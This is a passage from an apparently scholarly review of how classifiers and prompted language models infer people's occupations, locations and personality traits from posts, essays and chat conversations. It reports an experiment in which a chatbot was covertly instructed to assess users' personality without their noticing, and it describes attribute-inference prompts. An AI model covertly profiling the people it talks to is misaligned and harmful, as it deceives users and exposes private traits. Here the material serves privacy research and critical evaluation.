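A harder test is to make the classifier choose from a list of occupations. Preoţiuc-Pietro, Lampos and Aletras (2015), in *An analysis of the user occupational class through Twitter content*, used the nine major groups of the UK's occupational classification, which run from managers and directors down to "elementary occupations" such as shelf stacking. They searched Twitter for profiles that mentioned official job titles and took up to 200 accounts per title. After checking the accounts by hand, they rejected about half, including company accounts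 and people whose description did not show that they had the job. This left 5,191 users with 10.8 million tweets.

The researchers sorted Twitter's vocabulary into 200 clusters of words with similar uses and calculated how much each user drew on each cluster. They left out the profile descriptions, which would have given the answer away. Their best classifier was a Gaussian process, a method that makes similar predictions for similar users. It measures the similarity of two users, x and x′, as

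σ² exp(−Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)² / 2lᵢ²)

Here xᵢ is a user's score on cluster i, and σ² sets the overall scale. The method learns a length lᵢ for every cluster. If lᵢ is small, even a slight difference on that cluster makes two users dissimilar, so the cluster strongly affects the prediction. Clusters about art, health, beauty care and higher education were among the most informative.

The classifier predicted the right occupational group for 52.7% of users, while always guessing the largest group would have been right for 34.4%. Predictions from follower counts, tweeting frequency and similar statistics were no more accurate than guessing, so the useful information was in the text.

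Pappas and Mihalcea (2016), in *Predicting the Industry of Users on Social Media*, studied 22,880 American bloggers who had chosen an industry from a menu in their Blogger profile. Industry is a different target from occupation, since an accountant at a car maker works in the automotive industry. They used naive Bayes, a simple method that gives each industry the score

log P(industry) + Σ n(w) log P(w | industry)

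and picks the highest. P(industry) is the industry's share of the training sample, n(w) is how often the blogger used word w, and P(w | industry) is how common the word is among bloggers in that industry. The method is "naive" because it treats words as independent of one another. It reached 53.4% on 14 industries, compared with a baseline of 18.9%.

To make the studies easier to compare, the last column of the next table shows how much of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy each classifier closed using text alone.

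| Study | Classes | Source of labels | Accuracy from text | Baseline | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues | 9 occupational groups | Job titles in Twitter profiles, checked by hand | 52.7% | 34.4% | 28% |
| Same users, finer groups | 22 | Same | 33.9% | 15.6% | 22% |
| Same users, finest groups | 55 | Same | 29.2% | 3.4% | 27% |
| Li and colleagues | 9 or 10 occupational groups | Keywords in Twitter profiles | 33.0% | Not given | Unknown |
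| Pappas and Mihalcea | 14 industries | Menu choice in Blogger profiles | 53.4% | 18.9% | 43% |

The industry classifier did best, probably because of how Pappas and Mihalcea defined its classes. They merged Blogger's industries partly by shared technical terminology and excluded very broad ones, such as "Education" and "Student". The UK classification groups jobs largely by skill level. It puts mechanical engineers and doctors in one group but separates accountants from assistant accountants, who write about much the same things. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues' classifier mostly confused neighbouring groups, so it captured a user's general skill level better than the user's field of work.

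The classifier also relied on signs of social class that have little to do with any particular job. People in the two most skilled groups used corporate vocabulary more than three times as often as those in the four least skilled. The less skilled groups more often tweeted about beauty care or stretched their words, as in "yaaayy". Inferences from these signs are likely to be wrong about a cleaner who follows politics closely or a lawyer who stretches words.

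*Learning Multi-faceted Representations of Individuals from Heterogeneous Evidence using Neural Networks* (Li, Ritter and Jurafsky, 2015) reported an accuracy of 33.0% for a classifier that used only the words in tweets. The figure is hard to interpret because the paper gives no baseline and describes the task as having ten classes in one place and nine in another. If the largest class was as common as it was in Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues' data, the classifier did no better than always guessing that class.

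Li and colleagues raised accuracy to 40.2% by adding information about users' friends and other attributes. Aletras and Chamberlain (2018), in *Predicting Twitter User Socioeconomic Attributes with Network and Language Information*, also tested social connections, using the 4,625 accounts from the 2015 dataset that were still public. On these accounts, the text method reached 49.6%, a classifier using only whom people followed reached 50.4%, and the best combination reached 52.0%. An assistant's chat logs contain no list of followed accounts, so only the text result is relevant to them.

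Pappas and Mihalcea got a larger improvement, to 64.3%, by adding other text from the bloggers' profiles. Most of the improvement came from a free-text "occupation" field, so it largely reflects bloggers stating their jobs rather than a classifier inferring them from writing. That field alone predicted a person's industry better than all of their blog posts did.

Accuracy on one dataset is also a poor guide to accuracy on another. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (Davoudi, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) applied the 2015 word-cluster method to 383 verified Twitter accounts in 18 occupational groups from the US classification. The method was right only 22.1% of the time, while an older one based on individual words reached 55.8%. The word-cluster method probably had too few examples, with an average of about 21 people per group.

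### People who publish their job

Most of these studies used occupation labels that people had published about themselves, which makes the samples unusual. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues read the profile descriptions of 500 random Twitter users and found job information in only 20%. Li and colleagues could assign occupations to 12% of their users by keyword matching, and note that people in high-profile occupations are more likely to disclose them. Hu and colleagues used a still narrower sample of people who tweeted a lot and had set up a separate page linking their Twitter and LinkedIn accounts.

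Nurses who put "nurse" in their profiles probably also tweet about nursing more than colleagues who do not. A classifier trained on them learns to recognise people who talk about their work in public. The test users came from the same pool, so the published accuracy does not show how much worse the classifier would do on nurses who don't mention their job online. Measuring that would have required people who keep their job off the internet but are willing to tell a researcher.

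The samples also leave out people who do not fit the labels. Each study assigned one label per person, and none had a label for people without a job, although some bloggers had entered "Retired" or "momma" as their occupation. The industry classifier would therefore assign a retired teacher to one of its 14 industries.

*Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023), a study of how opinions about AI differ between occupations, used job titles found in profiles instead of such a classifier because the research team considered roughly 50% accuracy on nine classes unsatisfactory. The study could therefore include only people who had stated a job.

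### From posts to conversations

A few researchers trained classifiers on text closer to a chat. Tigunova, Yates and colleagues (2019), in *Listening between the Lines*, used film dialogue, Reddit discussions and short conversations written by paid participants. Their neural network learns how much weight to give each word and utterance, combines them into one representation of the speaker and ranks the possible professions. They scored it by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 point if the right profession comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, and averages the points over people.

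One version of the network scored .43 on film characters, .51 on Reddit users and .90 on the paid conversations. The score on the paid conversations was so high because participants had to work given facts into a few lines, and often wrote things like "I am an author". Film characters state their profession less often. The researchers calculated that a program that extracted every stated profession perfectly, and guessed at random when it found none, would score only .21 on the films. The network scored higher, so it could infer professions that the characters never mentioned, although screenwriters may make a character's job more obvious than it is in life. The word-cluster method from 2015 scored .25 on films and .27 on Reddit.

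Requests to an assistant may contain much more work vocabulary than tweets do, because many requests are for work. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) classifies 61.1% of Australian conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chat logs, as work-related, and cites OpenAI's figure of 37.3% for users worldwide. At either rate, a history of several months would contain plenty of work-related material.

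However, people in different jobs ask for similar kinds of help. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that writing is the main work-related use. One of them, the economist David Deming, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that educators use it most for documenting and recording information, not teaching. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) linked employees' use of ChatGPT at work to their job titles. They found specialities, such as debugging among engineers and tax questions among finance staff, but these did not outweigh the writing, communication and technical tasks that all roles share.

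The wording of a message can reveal the writer's occupation even when the task is common. People in any office might ask for help rewording a note, but the note about bed 4 also mentions a dose and a drowsy patient. Studies that sort messages by task therefore probably underestimate what a classifier could learn from the text itself.

A more serious difficulty is that people use assistants for work outside their own field. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) analysed more than 800,000 work-related messages from American ChatGPT users whose business accounts listed their role. It compared the task in each message with those that a US government database associates with the user's occupation. The study covered eight occupational groups, including design, engineering, finance and sales.

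| Type of task | Share of work messages |
|---|---|
| Common to many occupations | 61.5% |
| Typical of the user's own occupation | 21.8% |
| Typical of another occupation | 16.8% |

Of the messages that suggested an occupation, 43.5% suggested the wrong one. The figure was 75% for designers and 77% for customer-experience staff. Engineering tasks made up 7.4% of the messages from people in other fields, who often wanted help with a computer problem. Technical vocabulary was the best sign that a Twitter user was a software engineer, but in a chat log it may come from a salesperson who needs help fixing a website.

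A long chat history should make occupation easier to predict, because an engineer will ask about code more often than a salesperson. But a classifier trained on tweets has learned only that people who write about code tend to be engineers. It would need examples from chat logs to learn how engineers' requests differ from those of other people with a coding problem. It would also have to recognise tasks done for someone else, because a parent who pastes in a child's chemistry homework every week could easily be misclassified as a teacher.

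## Prompted language models tested on existing writing

A general language model such as GPT-4 can guess a person's job within seconds if a user pastes in the person's writing and asks what they do for a living. The model needs no labelled examples, and it can guess the writer's age, home town or level of anxiety in the same way. Since 2023, researchers have tested prompted models on much the same writing as trained classifiers, including Facebook posts, student essays and tweets. The models are very good at inferring some facts, such as where a person lives, and fairly good at inferring occupations, but their personality guesses are mostly no more accurate than those of trained classifiers.

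### How a prompted model makes a guess

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Reddit user who complains about a junction on the way to work, "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn". The user never mentions a city, but GPT-4 correctly answered Melbourne, giving as its reason that hook turns, in which drivers turn right from the left-hand lane, are particularly common there.

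The model receives the instructions, the person's writing and the question as one block of text. It then generates an answer by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Because the model learned from an enormous amount of text in which "hook turn" often appears near "Melbourne", a remark about a hook turn makes "Melbourne" a likely answer. A trained classifier could learn the same association only if its training sample included enough people who had mentioned hook turns and whose locations were known.

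Some guesses take several steps. In another of Staab and colleagues' examples, a user remembers watching the 1969 moon landing while in first grade. To estimate the user's age, the model has to derive a birth year from the fact that first-graders are about six, then subtract that year from the current one. The prompt therefore includes an instruction to reason step by step before answering. The model then generates its guess from text that includes this reasoning, so it can use "born around 1963" as if the user had written it.

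*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) reprints an adapted version of this prompt. The prompt casts the model as an "expert investigator", opens with "Let us play a guessing game" and requires three guesses. The prompt in *GraphProfiler* (2026) is more cautious. It covers one attribute at a time, forbids guesses from stereotypes and tells the model to answer "Unknown" if the texts do not support an inference. It also requires a confidence rating from 1 to 5 and a short reason.

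When a model gives a reason for its guess, the particular words it cites help readers check the guess. But the model generates the reason in the same way as the guess, so the reason is not a record of how the model reached the guess. Peters and Matz (2023) say in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* that they do not know which cues their models relied on.

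Models have also learned how attributes correlate in a population. Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 census records from New York with one field missing. To predict income, for example, it had the person's area, marital status, occupation, citizenship and sex. Without seeing any examples, GPT-4 predicted income, sex and place of birth nearly as well as classifiers trained on about 100,000 records. Such associations can also produce stereotyped errors, as when a model assumes that a nurse is a woman.

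### The Reddit experiment

Staab and colleagues' main experiment used 520 randomly chosen Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. The comments came from 381 forums likely to contain personal information. The researchers read the profiles and labelled eight attributes wherever they could, rating each label from 1 to 5 for certainty and for difficulty. They then asked nine language models to infer the same attributes and counted a model's first guess as correct if it matched the label.

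| Attribute | Labels used | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% |
| All | 1,066 | 85.5% |

GPT-4 was the most accurate model, and one of its three guesses was right for 95.2% of labels. Larger models generally did better, with Meta's Llama 2 reaching 51% in its smallest version and 66% in its largest. The researchers spent about 112 hours on the labelling, while GPT-4 needed 5 to 20 seconds per profile. They estimate that the model was 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper than a person, partly because one person can run many requests at once.

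GPT-4 also had less information than the annotators, who could see the names of the forums and search the web for the hardest cases. The annotators needed forum names, such as one for Houston, to infer 51 of the labels, and GPT-4 inferred many of these from the comments alone. General knowledge seems to have helped. On five attributes that the researchers also used to test anonymisation, GPT-4 got 84% of labels right at the fourth level of difficulty, which often required a web search but little reasoning, and 78% at the third level, which required more reasoning.

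To check whether the models had already seen these comments in training, the researchers gave several models the beginnings of 720 long comments and compared the continuations with the originals. The models reproduced a few jokes, web addresses and other widely copied passages, but not the users' own writing.

### What the 85.5% leaves out

The overall figure is weak evidence of accuracy on occupation, because 63% of the labels concern sex, location or relationship status and only 7% concern occupation. GPT-4 got 53 of the 74 occupation labels right (71.6%). With so few cases, the 95% interval is about 60% to 81%. It got 25 of the 40 income labels right, with an interval of about 47% to 76%.

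Many of the occupation labels were also easy to infer. The annotators assigned 79 and dropped the five they were not at least "quite certain" about. Of the remaining 74, they had given 43 the easiest grade. Staab and colleagues' example of this grade is a comment whose writer says he is an entrepreneur, so the model only has to extract the stated job.

On the five attributes mentioned above, GPT-4 got about 85% of the easiest labels right. If it did equally well on the easy occupation labels, it got roughly 37 of those 43 right. That would leave roughly 16 correct answers among the 31 harder labels, or slightly more than half. This would still be far better than chance, since the possible answers include every job.

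The annotators found usable evidence of an occupation in only 14% of the profiles. The experiment does not show whether GPT-4 also named jobs for the other 446 people. Someone who used the model to profile a whole forum would get any such guesses too, and could not easily tell which ones were based on evidence.

Annotators inferred the labels from the Reddit users' text, and nobody asked the users whether the labels were correct. When a second annotator labelled about a quarter of the dataset, the two annotators agreed on 222 of the 246 labels that both were fairly sure of, and GPT-4 matched 92.7% of those 222. This suggests that GPT-4 interprets profiles much as a careful person does, though the annotators and the model could have made the same mistakes.

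Staab and colleagues checked one attribute, sex, against a better record, a 2018 competition dataset in which the sex of each Twitter author was known. GPT-4 was right for 90% of 1,900 authors, compared with 82% for the best classifier trained for the competition, although the two were tested on different samples. They did not run a similar check for occupation.

Staab and colleagues kept the profiles private to protect the users, so other researchers cannot easily repeat the experiment with newer models. *SPARC* (2026) describes one public substitute, SynthPAI, which contains over 7,800 comments that language models wrote while playing invented people. A correct guess about an invented person shows that a model can find clues that another model put into the text, but real users may leave fewer clues, or misleading ones.

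### Personality scored against questionnaires

Participants in the personality studies had filled in questionnaires, which gave the researchers better ground truth than the Reddit annotators had. The table shows correlations between the models' ratings and the questionnaire scores for openness (O), conscientiousness (C), extraversion (E), agreeableness (A) and neuroticism (N). The last row repeats the results of the trained Facebook model for comparison.

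| Study and model | Text | O | C | E | A | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Matz, GPT-4 | Facebook posts | .33 | .26 | .32 | .32 | .29 |
| Piastra and Catellani, GPT-4o | Student essays | .27 | .26 | .28 | .24 | .28 |
| Piastra and Catellani, GPT-4o | Tweets | −.04 | .20 | .13 | .09 | .26 |
| Yang and Li, GPT-5.4 | Spoken answers about a picture | .14 | .09 | .46 | .18 | .13 |
| Park and colleagues, trained model | Facebook posts | .43 | .37 | .42 | .35 | .35 |

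Peters and Matz tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the status updates of 1,000 users of myPersonality, the Facebook application that also supplied the trained model's data. They gave the models each person's latest 200 updates in batches of 20, asked for a rating from 1 to 5 on each trait, and averaged the ratings. The average correlation was .27 for GPT-3.5 and .31 for GPT-4, or .29 across both, compared with .38 for the trained model. By the median formula, a correlation of .31 corresponds to placing about 60% of people on the correct side of the median, and .38 to about 62%, so the trained model's advantage is small.

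The prompted models reached most of the trained model's accuracy even though they had not learned from any labelled Facebook users. Peters and Matz also found that most correlations came close to their maximum well before the models had read all 200 updates.

Piastra and Catellani tested GPT-4o on 2,347 of the student essays that researchers had long used to train classifiers. With the best of several prompts for each trait, the correlations ranged from .25 for agreeableness to .29 for neuroticism. GPT-4o did better on every trait than the word-list classifiers of 2007, but probably no better than the transformer that Saeteros and colleagues fine-tuned on the same essays. Adding questionnaire items or lists of adjectives to the prompt made almost no difference.

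GPT-4o did much worse on tweets by 294 people. Some of the difference may be due to the questionnaire, which had only two questions per trait. GPT-4o was most confident about extraversion and openness, with average stated confidence of .80 and .79 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its estimates of those traits correlated with the questionnaire scores at only .10 and −.03. On the essays, GPT-4o was more confident when it gave higher trait scores, and its more confident estimates were less accurate.

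Interviews are closer to a conversation with an assistant, but the results are no better. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) tested three models on transcripts of interviews in which 518 American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. The highest correlation was .25, for conscientiousness, and no other trait exceeded .15. Conscientiousness was not consistently easier to infer. In *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations* (2025), GPT-4o's ratings of it correlated with questionnaire scores at −.06.

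The interview ratings were also very consistent. When Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-4o mini three times on the same transcripts, agreement between runs ranged from .81 for agreeableness to 1.00 for conscientiousness. This consistency could make the ratings seem more trustworthy than they are, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Asking the models to reason step by step did not raise the correlations. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such reasoning suits questions of fact, while signs of personality are spread thinly through a person's language.

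*Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (2026) reports better results for language models that rated people from spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. Agreement with self-reports was comparable to or higher than benchmarks such as agreement between people and the accuracy of purpose-built models. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell what kind of person you are*, the ratings also predicted people's emotions, stress, social behaviour and mental health diagnoses. The type of text may explain part of the improvement, since people probably reveal more about themselves in a diary than in a tweet. It can't explain all of it, because the student essays were also streams of thought and the correlations there stayed below .30.

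### Ratings that are too kind or too harsh

A prompted model that rates each person separately has no reference group. A questionnaire score of 3.5 for agreeableness may be below average among the people in a study, but the model is not given that average. Its ratings can therefore be wrong in the same direction for almost everyone.

In *Can ChatGPT read who you are?* (2024), Derner, Kučera and colleagues asked 155 Czechs to write four short letters each: a job application, a holiday letter, a complaint and an apology. GPT-3.5 tended to rate the writers as agreeable, extraverted and emotionally stable. It rated 84% to 91% of letters by highly agreeable people as highly agreeable, depending on the prompt, but rated at most 13 of 168 letters by introverts as introverted. It recognised high neuroticism in only 6% to 31% of letters by people who had reported it, while two human readers recognised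 it in 60% and 41%.

GPT-3.5's scores were on average closer to the self-reports than those of either human reader, but correlations were weak for all three. A model that gives nearly everyone a typical score will usually be close to their self-reports even if it cannot tell people apart. In Piastra and Catellani's tweet data, for example, GPT-4o's openness scores were close to the self-reports, although the correlation was slightly negative.

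In other kinds of text, the models err in the opposite direction. On Facebook posts, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overestimated neuroticism and underestimated agreeableness and conscientiousness. The students who wrote the essays rated their own neuroticism in the middle of the scale, on average, while GPT-4o rated it close to the top. This is probably because models treat the tone of a text as the writer's personality. People sound warm in an apology and anxious in stream-of-consciousness writing, whatever they are usually like. If so, no single correction would work for every kind of writing.

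Errors also differed between men and women. In Peters and Matz's questionnaires, women scored slightly higher than men on agreeableness and clearly higher on neuroticism. The models rated women as much more agreeable and as more open, conscientious and extraverted, but their neuroticism ratings showed no difference. Correlations were similar within each sex, so the models could rank people of the same sex about equally well for men and women, but an employer who compared a man's rating with a woman's would be misled.

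*Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) reports similar problems when five models classified writers as having or lacking a trait. Adding psychological descriptions to the prompt made the models more likely to label the trait as present. No combination of model and prompt was consistently reliable across the three datasets. Models often recognised one class well and mostly missed the other, which the overall accuracy figures did not show.

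### Newer results on occupation and personality

In a 2026 study, Davoudi and colleagues gave four language models 50 tweets from each of 383 verified Twitter accounts. The models had to pick one occupational group for each account, first from a list of 18 and then from a more detailed list of 38. The study also included two older classifiers.

| Model | 18 groups | 38 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.3% | 61.9% |
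| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.3% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o | 67.6% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.2 | 35.8% | 2.6% |
| BART, fine-tuned on some of the accounts | 70.1% | 50.6% |

BART, an older and much smaller language model, was about as accurate as GPT-4o and DeepSeek on the shorter list after training on a fifth of the labelled data. The published percentages suggest that Davoudi and colleagues tested it on only 77 accounts, so even Gemini's lead of eight points could be due to chance. The study was published in 2026 but used language models from 2024, and current ones may well do better.

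The accounts were also easier to classify than those of ordinary users. All were verified, active and had a filled-in profile, and the researchers assigned the correct occupations by reading the profiles and tweets. Even so, models can miss an occupation that the user states. One user tweeted that they were a "Certified Emergency Manager". Gemini chose the researchers' label, "other protective service workers", but GPT-4o chose counsellors and social workers, apparently because of hashtags such as #SelfCare, and DeepSeek chose firefighters.

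Some of the errors may come from overlapping categories in the list. It has separate entries for "management", "management, business, and financial" and "management, business, science, and arts" occupations, so a model could choose a defensible group and still be marked wrong. The most common mistakes on the longer list were confusions between entertainers and media workers. The comparison also lacks a baseline that always guesses the largest group, which could do quite well among verified accounts if many belong to performers and journalists.

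For personality, Yang and Li tested much newer models. GPT-5.4's ratings correlated with questionnaire scores at .46 for extraversion, the highest figure in the table above, but at .18 or less for every other trait. DeepSeek 3.2 showed the same pattern. The task probably favoured extraversion, because participants had to say which character in a social scene was most like them at work, with family and with friends. They also answered during workplace training, where few people would want to sound anxious or careless, so their answers probably gave the models little evidence of those traits.

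Yang and Li also tried a method that combines prompting with training. A language model first listed the evidence for each trait in every answer and noted whether speakers were describing their own behaviour or an ideal. A regression fitted to other participants' questionnaire scores then converted this evidence into trait scores. With DeepSeek 3.2, the average correlation rose from .17 for direct ratings to .26. R² rose from below zero to .07, which made the predictions slightly better than predicting the average score for everyone.

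Most of this gain seems to have come from the training. Before the regression, DeepSeek's evidence scores for conscientiousness correlated with the questionnaire at .07, compared with .04 for its direct ratings. After the regression, the correlation for the evidence scores rose to .29. Yang and Li do not attribute the improvement to the evidence-gathering step alone, because the direct ratings had no comparable training stage.

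### Why jobs are easier to infer than traits

A single phrase can be strong evidence of a job. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a writer is a nurse after reading a phrase:

new odds = old odds × (how often nurses use the phrase / how often others use it)

If 2% of users are nurses, the prior odds that a user is a nurse are 1 to 49. Suppose nurses are 200 times as likely as other people to write something like "second dose at six, still drowsy". If a user writes such a phrase, the odds become 200 to 49, a probability of about 80%. A model trained on a lot of medical text can recognise such a phrase even if it was never given examples labelled as written by nurses.

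Words associated with personality are much weaker evidence. Suppose that half of all users are extraverts and that extraverts use a certain word 1.3 times as often as introverts. Seeing the word once raises the probability that a user is an extravert from 50% to about 57%. Ten such words would raise it to 93% if they were independent, but they usually are not. If "party", "tonight" and "love you" all come from one weekend, together they add little more evidence than one alone.

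General knowledge also helps less with personality traits than with location. "Hook turn" points to Melbourne whoever writes it, but an agreeable person can write "I hate it when", as happened in one of the student essays. To infer character from wording, a model would need information about how the writer usually behaves and how other people write in the same situation.

Differences in method exaggerate the gap between accuracy on occupation and accuracy on personality. The Reddit and Twitter researchers scored occupation guesses against what a person could tell from the text, and the Reddit annotators left out people who had given no usable clue. The personality researchers scored trait guesses against questionnaire results rather than a reader's judgment, and they kept people whose writing revealed nothing. A model's accuracy on occupation would fall if it had to name the job of every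 user, including those who never write about work.

### Prompted models and trained classifiers compared

| | Trained classifier | Prompted language model |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled data needed | Usually hundreds to tens of thousands of people | None to make guesses, but some to measure their accuracy |
| Possible outputs | Only the labels or scores it was fitted to | Any attribute that someone can describe in words |
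| Evidence used | Features that varied with the label in the training sample | Anything in the text, combined with general knowledge and learned associations |
| Calibration (whether scores and confidence match reality) | Fitted to the training sample, but may be wrong for other groups or kinds of text | Often too high or too low, and stated confidence is a poor guide |
| Cost | High for collecting data, very low per person afterwards | Very low to set up, then a small charge for each person |
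| Typical errors | Assigns a label to people whom no label fits, and relies on words that mean something else in other texts | Stereotypes, unsupported claims, and mistaking the tone of a text for character |
| How to audit it | Measure errors on new people; in simple models, inspect the weight of each word | Measure errors on new people and check the stated reasons, which may not be the real causes |
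| How to limit it to one purpose | Built in, since a job classifier cannot output a neuroticism score | Depends on who controls the prompt, since a changed question produces a different inference |

Because prompting is cheap, people who could never have collected training data can now make these inferences. Davoudi and colleagues spent an estimated $220 on language models for all their experiments, which covered inferring occupations and interests as well as two other tasks. Training a personality model, by contrast, required a popular Facebook application and years of questionnaires. However, without labelled data, there is no reliable way to find out how often the guesses are wrong.

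*The Personalization Mirage* (2026) sorts claims about a user into those the user stated, reasonable one-step inferences, stereotypes based on a group or occupation, and fabrications with no support. Suppose a user says only that she works night shifts on a ward. "Works in healthcare" would be a reasonable inference, "is caring" a stereotype and "has two children" a fabrication. A trained job classifier can also rely on stereotypes, but unlike a prompted model, it cannot output a claim about children because it has no label for them.

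An audit may also become outdated if the provider changes the model. Staab and colleagues note that they could not fully control which versions of the commercial models they used, because the models ran on the providers' servers. A company that relies on such a model would need to repeat its tests after each change, whereas developers who keep a trained classifier on their own computers can test it once and leave it unchanged.

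Trained models still outperform prompted ones when there is labelled data from enough people and the new texts resemble the training texts. This is clearest for personality, as the Facebook results and Yang and Li's regression show. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* reaches the same conclusion for written answers to personality questions. Agreement with self-reports was higher for models that were more advanced and better adapted to the task, and lowest for prompted models with no training on the task.

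Prompting can work better than training a model when few people have been labelled. In Yang and Li's sample of 374, a regression on word categories averaged a correlation of .08, and one on embeddings (lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent text) averaged .12. GPT-5.4 averaged .20 without any training on the sample. Prompting is also the obvious choice for an attribute that nobody has labelled, such as whether a user is about to change jobs.

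The two approaches increasingly use the same models. *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (2025) compares three ways of using a language model to infer personality from interviews: asking it for trait scores, fine-tuning a model on labelled transcripts, and feeding embeddings into a regression. An assistant's provider could use any of them. To infer occupation, it could use the conversations of users who have stated their jobs as labelled examples, without needing a survey. Such a classifier would have the same weakness as those trained on people who publish their job on Twitter, because users who state their jobs may not be representative of the rest.

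## Experiments in which people talk to a chatbot

Unlike the language model in the tests described so far, a chatbot can influence what people say by asking questions. In several experiments, people have talked to a chatbot and filled in a personality questionnaire, so that researchers could compare guesses based on the conversation with the questionnaire answers. These guesses were more accurate than most guesses from existing text when the chatbot asked about the user's character, but barely better than chance when it only answered requests.

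### Fifteen messages to GPT-4

In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) recruited 600 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants; their final sample was 566. Each participant sent 15 messages to a chatbot built on GPT-4, then rated the conversation and filled in the 60-item BFI-2 personality questionnaire. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, but not what the study was about.

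The researchers gave the chatbot one of three instructions, which participants could not see. One was to estimate the user's Big Five traits during a natural conversation without letting the user notice. Another was to get to know the user as if they had just met. The third was only to be a helpful assistant. The researchers also told each participant either to have a natural conversation or to use the chatbot as they would normally use ChatGPT. Each of the six combinations had about 90 to 100 people.

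GPT-4 then rated the user on every trait three times from each transcript, and the researchers averaged the ratings. The table shows the correlations with the questionnaire for openness (O), conscientiousness (C), extraversion (E), agreeableness (A) and neuroticism (N), averaged over the two groups of participants. The last column uses the median formula.

| Chatbot's task | O | C | E | A | N | Mean | Correct side of the median |
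|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess personality covertly | .41 | .35 | .54 | .36 | .55 | .443 | 65% |
| Get to know the user | .24 | .15 | .19 | .27 | .24 | .218 | 57% |
| Be a helpful assistant | .11 | .03 | .09 | .20 | .16 | .117 | 54% |

The instructions to participants made no significant difference, so accuracy depended mainly on what the chatbot did. With only 15 messages per person, the assessing chatbot reached a higher average correlation than GPT-4 did on Facebook posts (.31) or the trained Facebook model (.38), though the samples and questionnaires differed. It was less accurate than the peers in Soto and John's study, whose ratings correlated with BFI-2 self-ratings at .56 on average.

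Questions probably helped because they produced text about the trait itself. Someone who is asked how they handle a stressful week will say something relevant to neuroticism, while someone who wants a recipe may not.

However, GPT-4 underestimated extraversion by about 1.2 points and neuroticism by about 1.6 points on a five-point scale across all conditions. It had overestimated neuroticism from Facebook posts, perhaps because people sound more anxious in status updates than when talking to a chatbot.

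Peters and colleagues also compared accuracy between groups defined by sex, age, race, education and income. Only two of the 25 comparisons showed a significant difference, both between people with lower and higher incomes. We would expect one or two such results by chance, so this is little evidence that accuracy differs between groups, although the groups were too small to rule out a difference.

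### Why the plain assistant is closest to ordinary use

Most people open an assistant to get something done. The plain version of the chatbot suited that kind of use because it responded to requests and did not ask personal questions. The group that used this version as they would use ChatGPT is the closest match to ordinary use. Their average correlation was .109, so about 535 people in 1,000 would be placed on the correct side of the median, compared with 500 for a coin toss.

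Even this small advantage is uncertain for most traits. Of the ten correlations for the plain assistant, only one has a 95% interval that excludes zero. Combining the two groups of participants gives intervals of roughly .05 to .33 for agreeableness and .01 to .30 for neuroticism. For the other three traits, the true correlation could be zero.

The experiment may underestimate what people reveal in ordinary use, because participants had to think of something to ask. Peters and colleagues note that people with a genuine need might say more about their daily lives. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) supports this to some extent. It measures how often users share personal data in their ChatGPT conversations and concludes that this is "not a rare phenomenon".

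Not all deployed chatbots behave like the plain version, either. A provider can instruct its assistant to be friendly and curious because users like it, without intending to measure anyone's personality. The conversations would then resemble those in the middle row of the table, where correlations were nearly twice as high.

### Whether a longer history would help

An obvious objection to these results is that regular users have sent an assistant far more than 15 messages. More conversations help if the errors in them cancel out. Suppose that a rating based on one conversation correlates with the trait at r, and that ratings of the same person from different conversations correlate with one another at ρ. The average of k such ratings then correlates with the trait at

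r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

For the plain assistant, r is .117. If ρ were .2, averaging ten conversations would raise the correlation to .22, and no number of conversations could raise it above .26. If ρ were .5, ten conversations would raise it only to .16, with a ceiling of .17. A high ρ means the model makes similar mistakes in each conversation, for example because a user always writes in the brisk tone of their job. Peters and colleagues could not estimate ρ because each participant had only one conversation. A model that read the whole history at once might also detect patterns that separate ratings miss.

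Tests with longer transcripts suggest that extra text can soon stop improving accuracy. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini different amounts of each transcript from their interviews with American adults, described in the previous section. With 100 tokens (words or parts of words), most correlations were below .06. With 1,000 tokens, they rose to about .22 for agreeableness and .21 for conscientiousness, but using the full transcript did not improve them further.

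In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) used the same interviews, in which people spoke 2,955 words on average. Prompting GPT-5 mini, a newer model, still gave weak and inconsistent results. GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned on 80% of the participants and tested on the rest, reached .72 for conscientiousness in the better of two training runs.

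The transcripts may therefore contain much more information than a prompted model can use. But the participants came from five separate studies, including studies of firefighters, patients with multiple sclerosis and first-year students. If average trait scores differed between these groups, a fine-tuned model could improve its predictions just by identifying each person's group.

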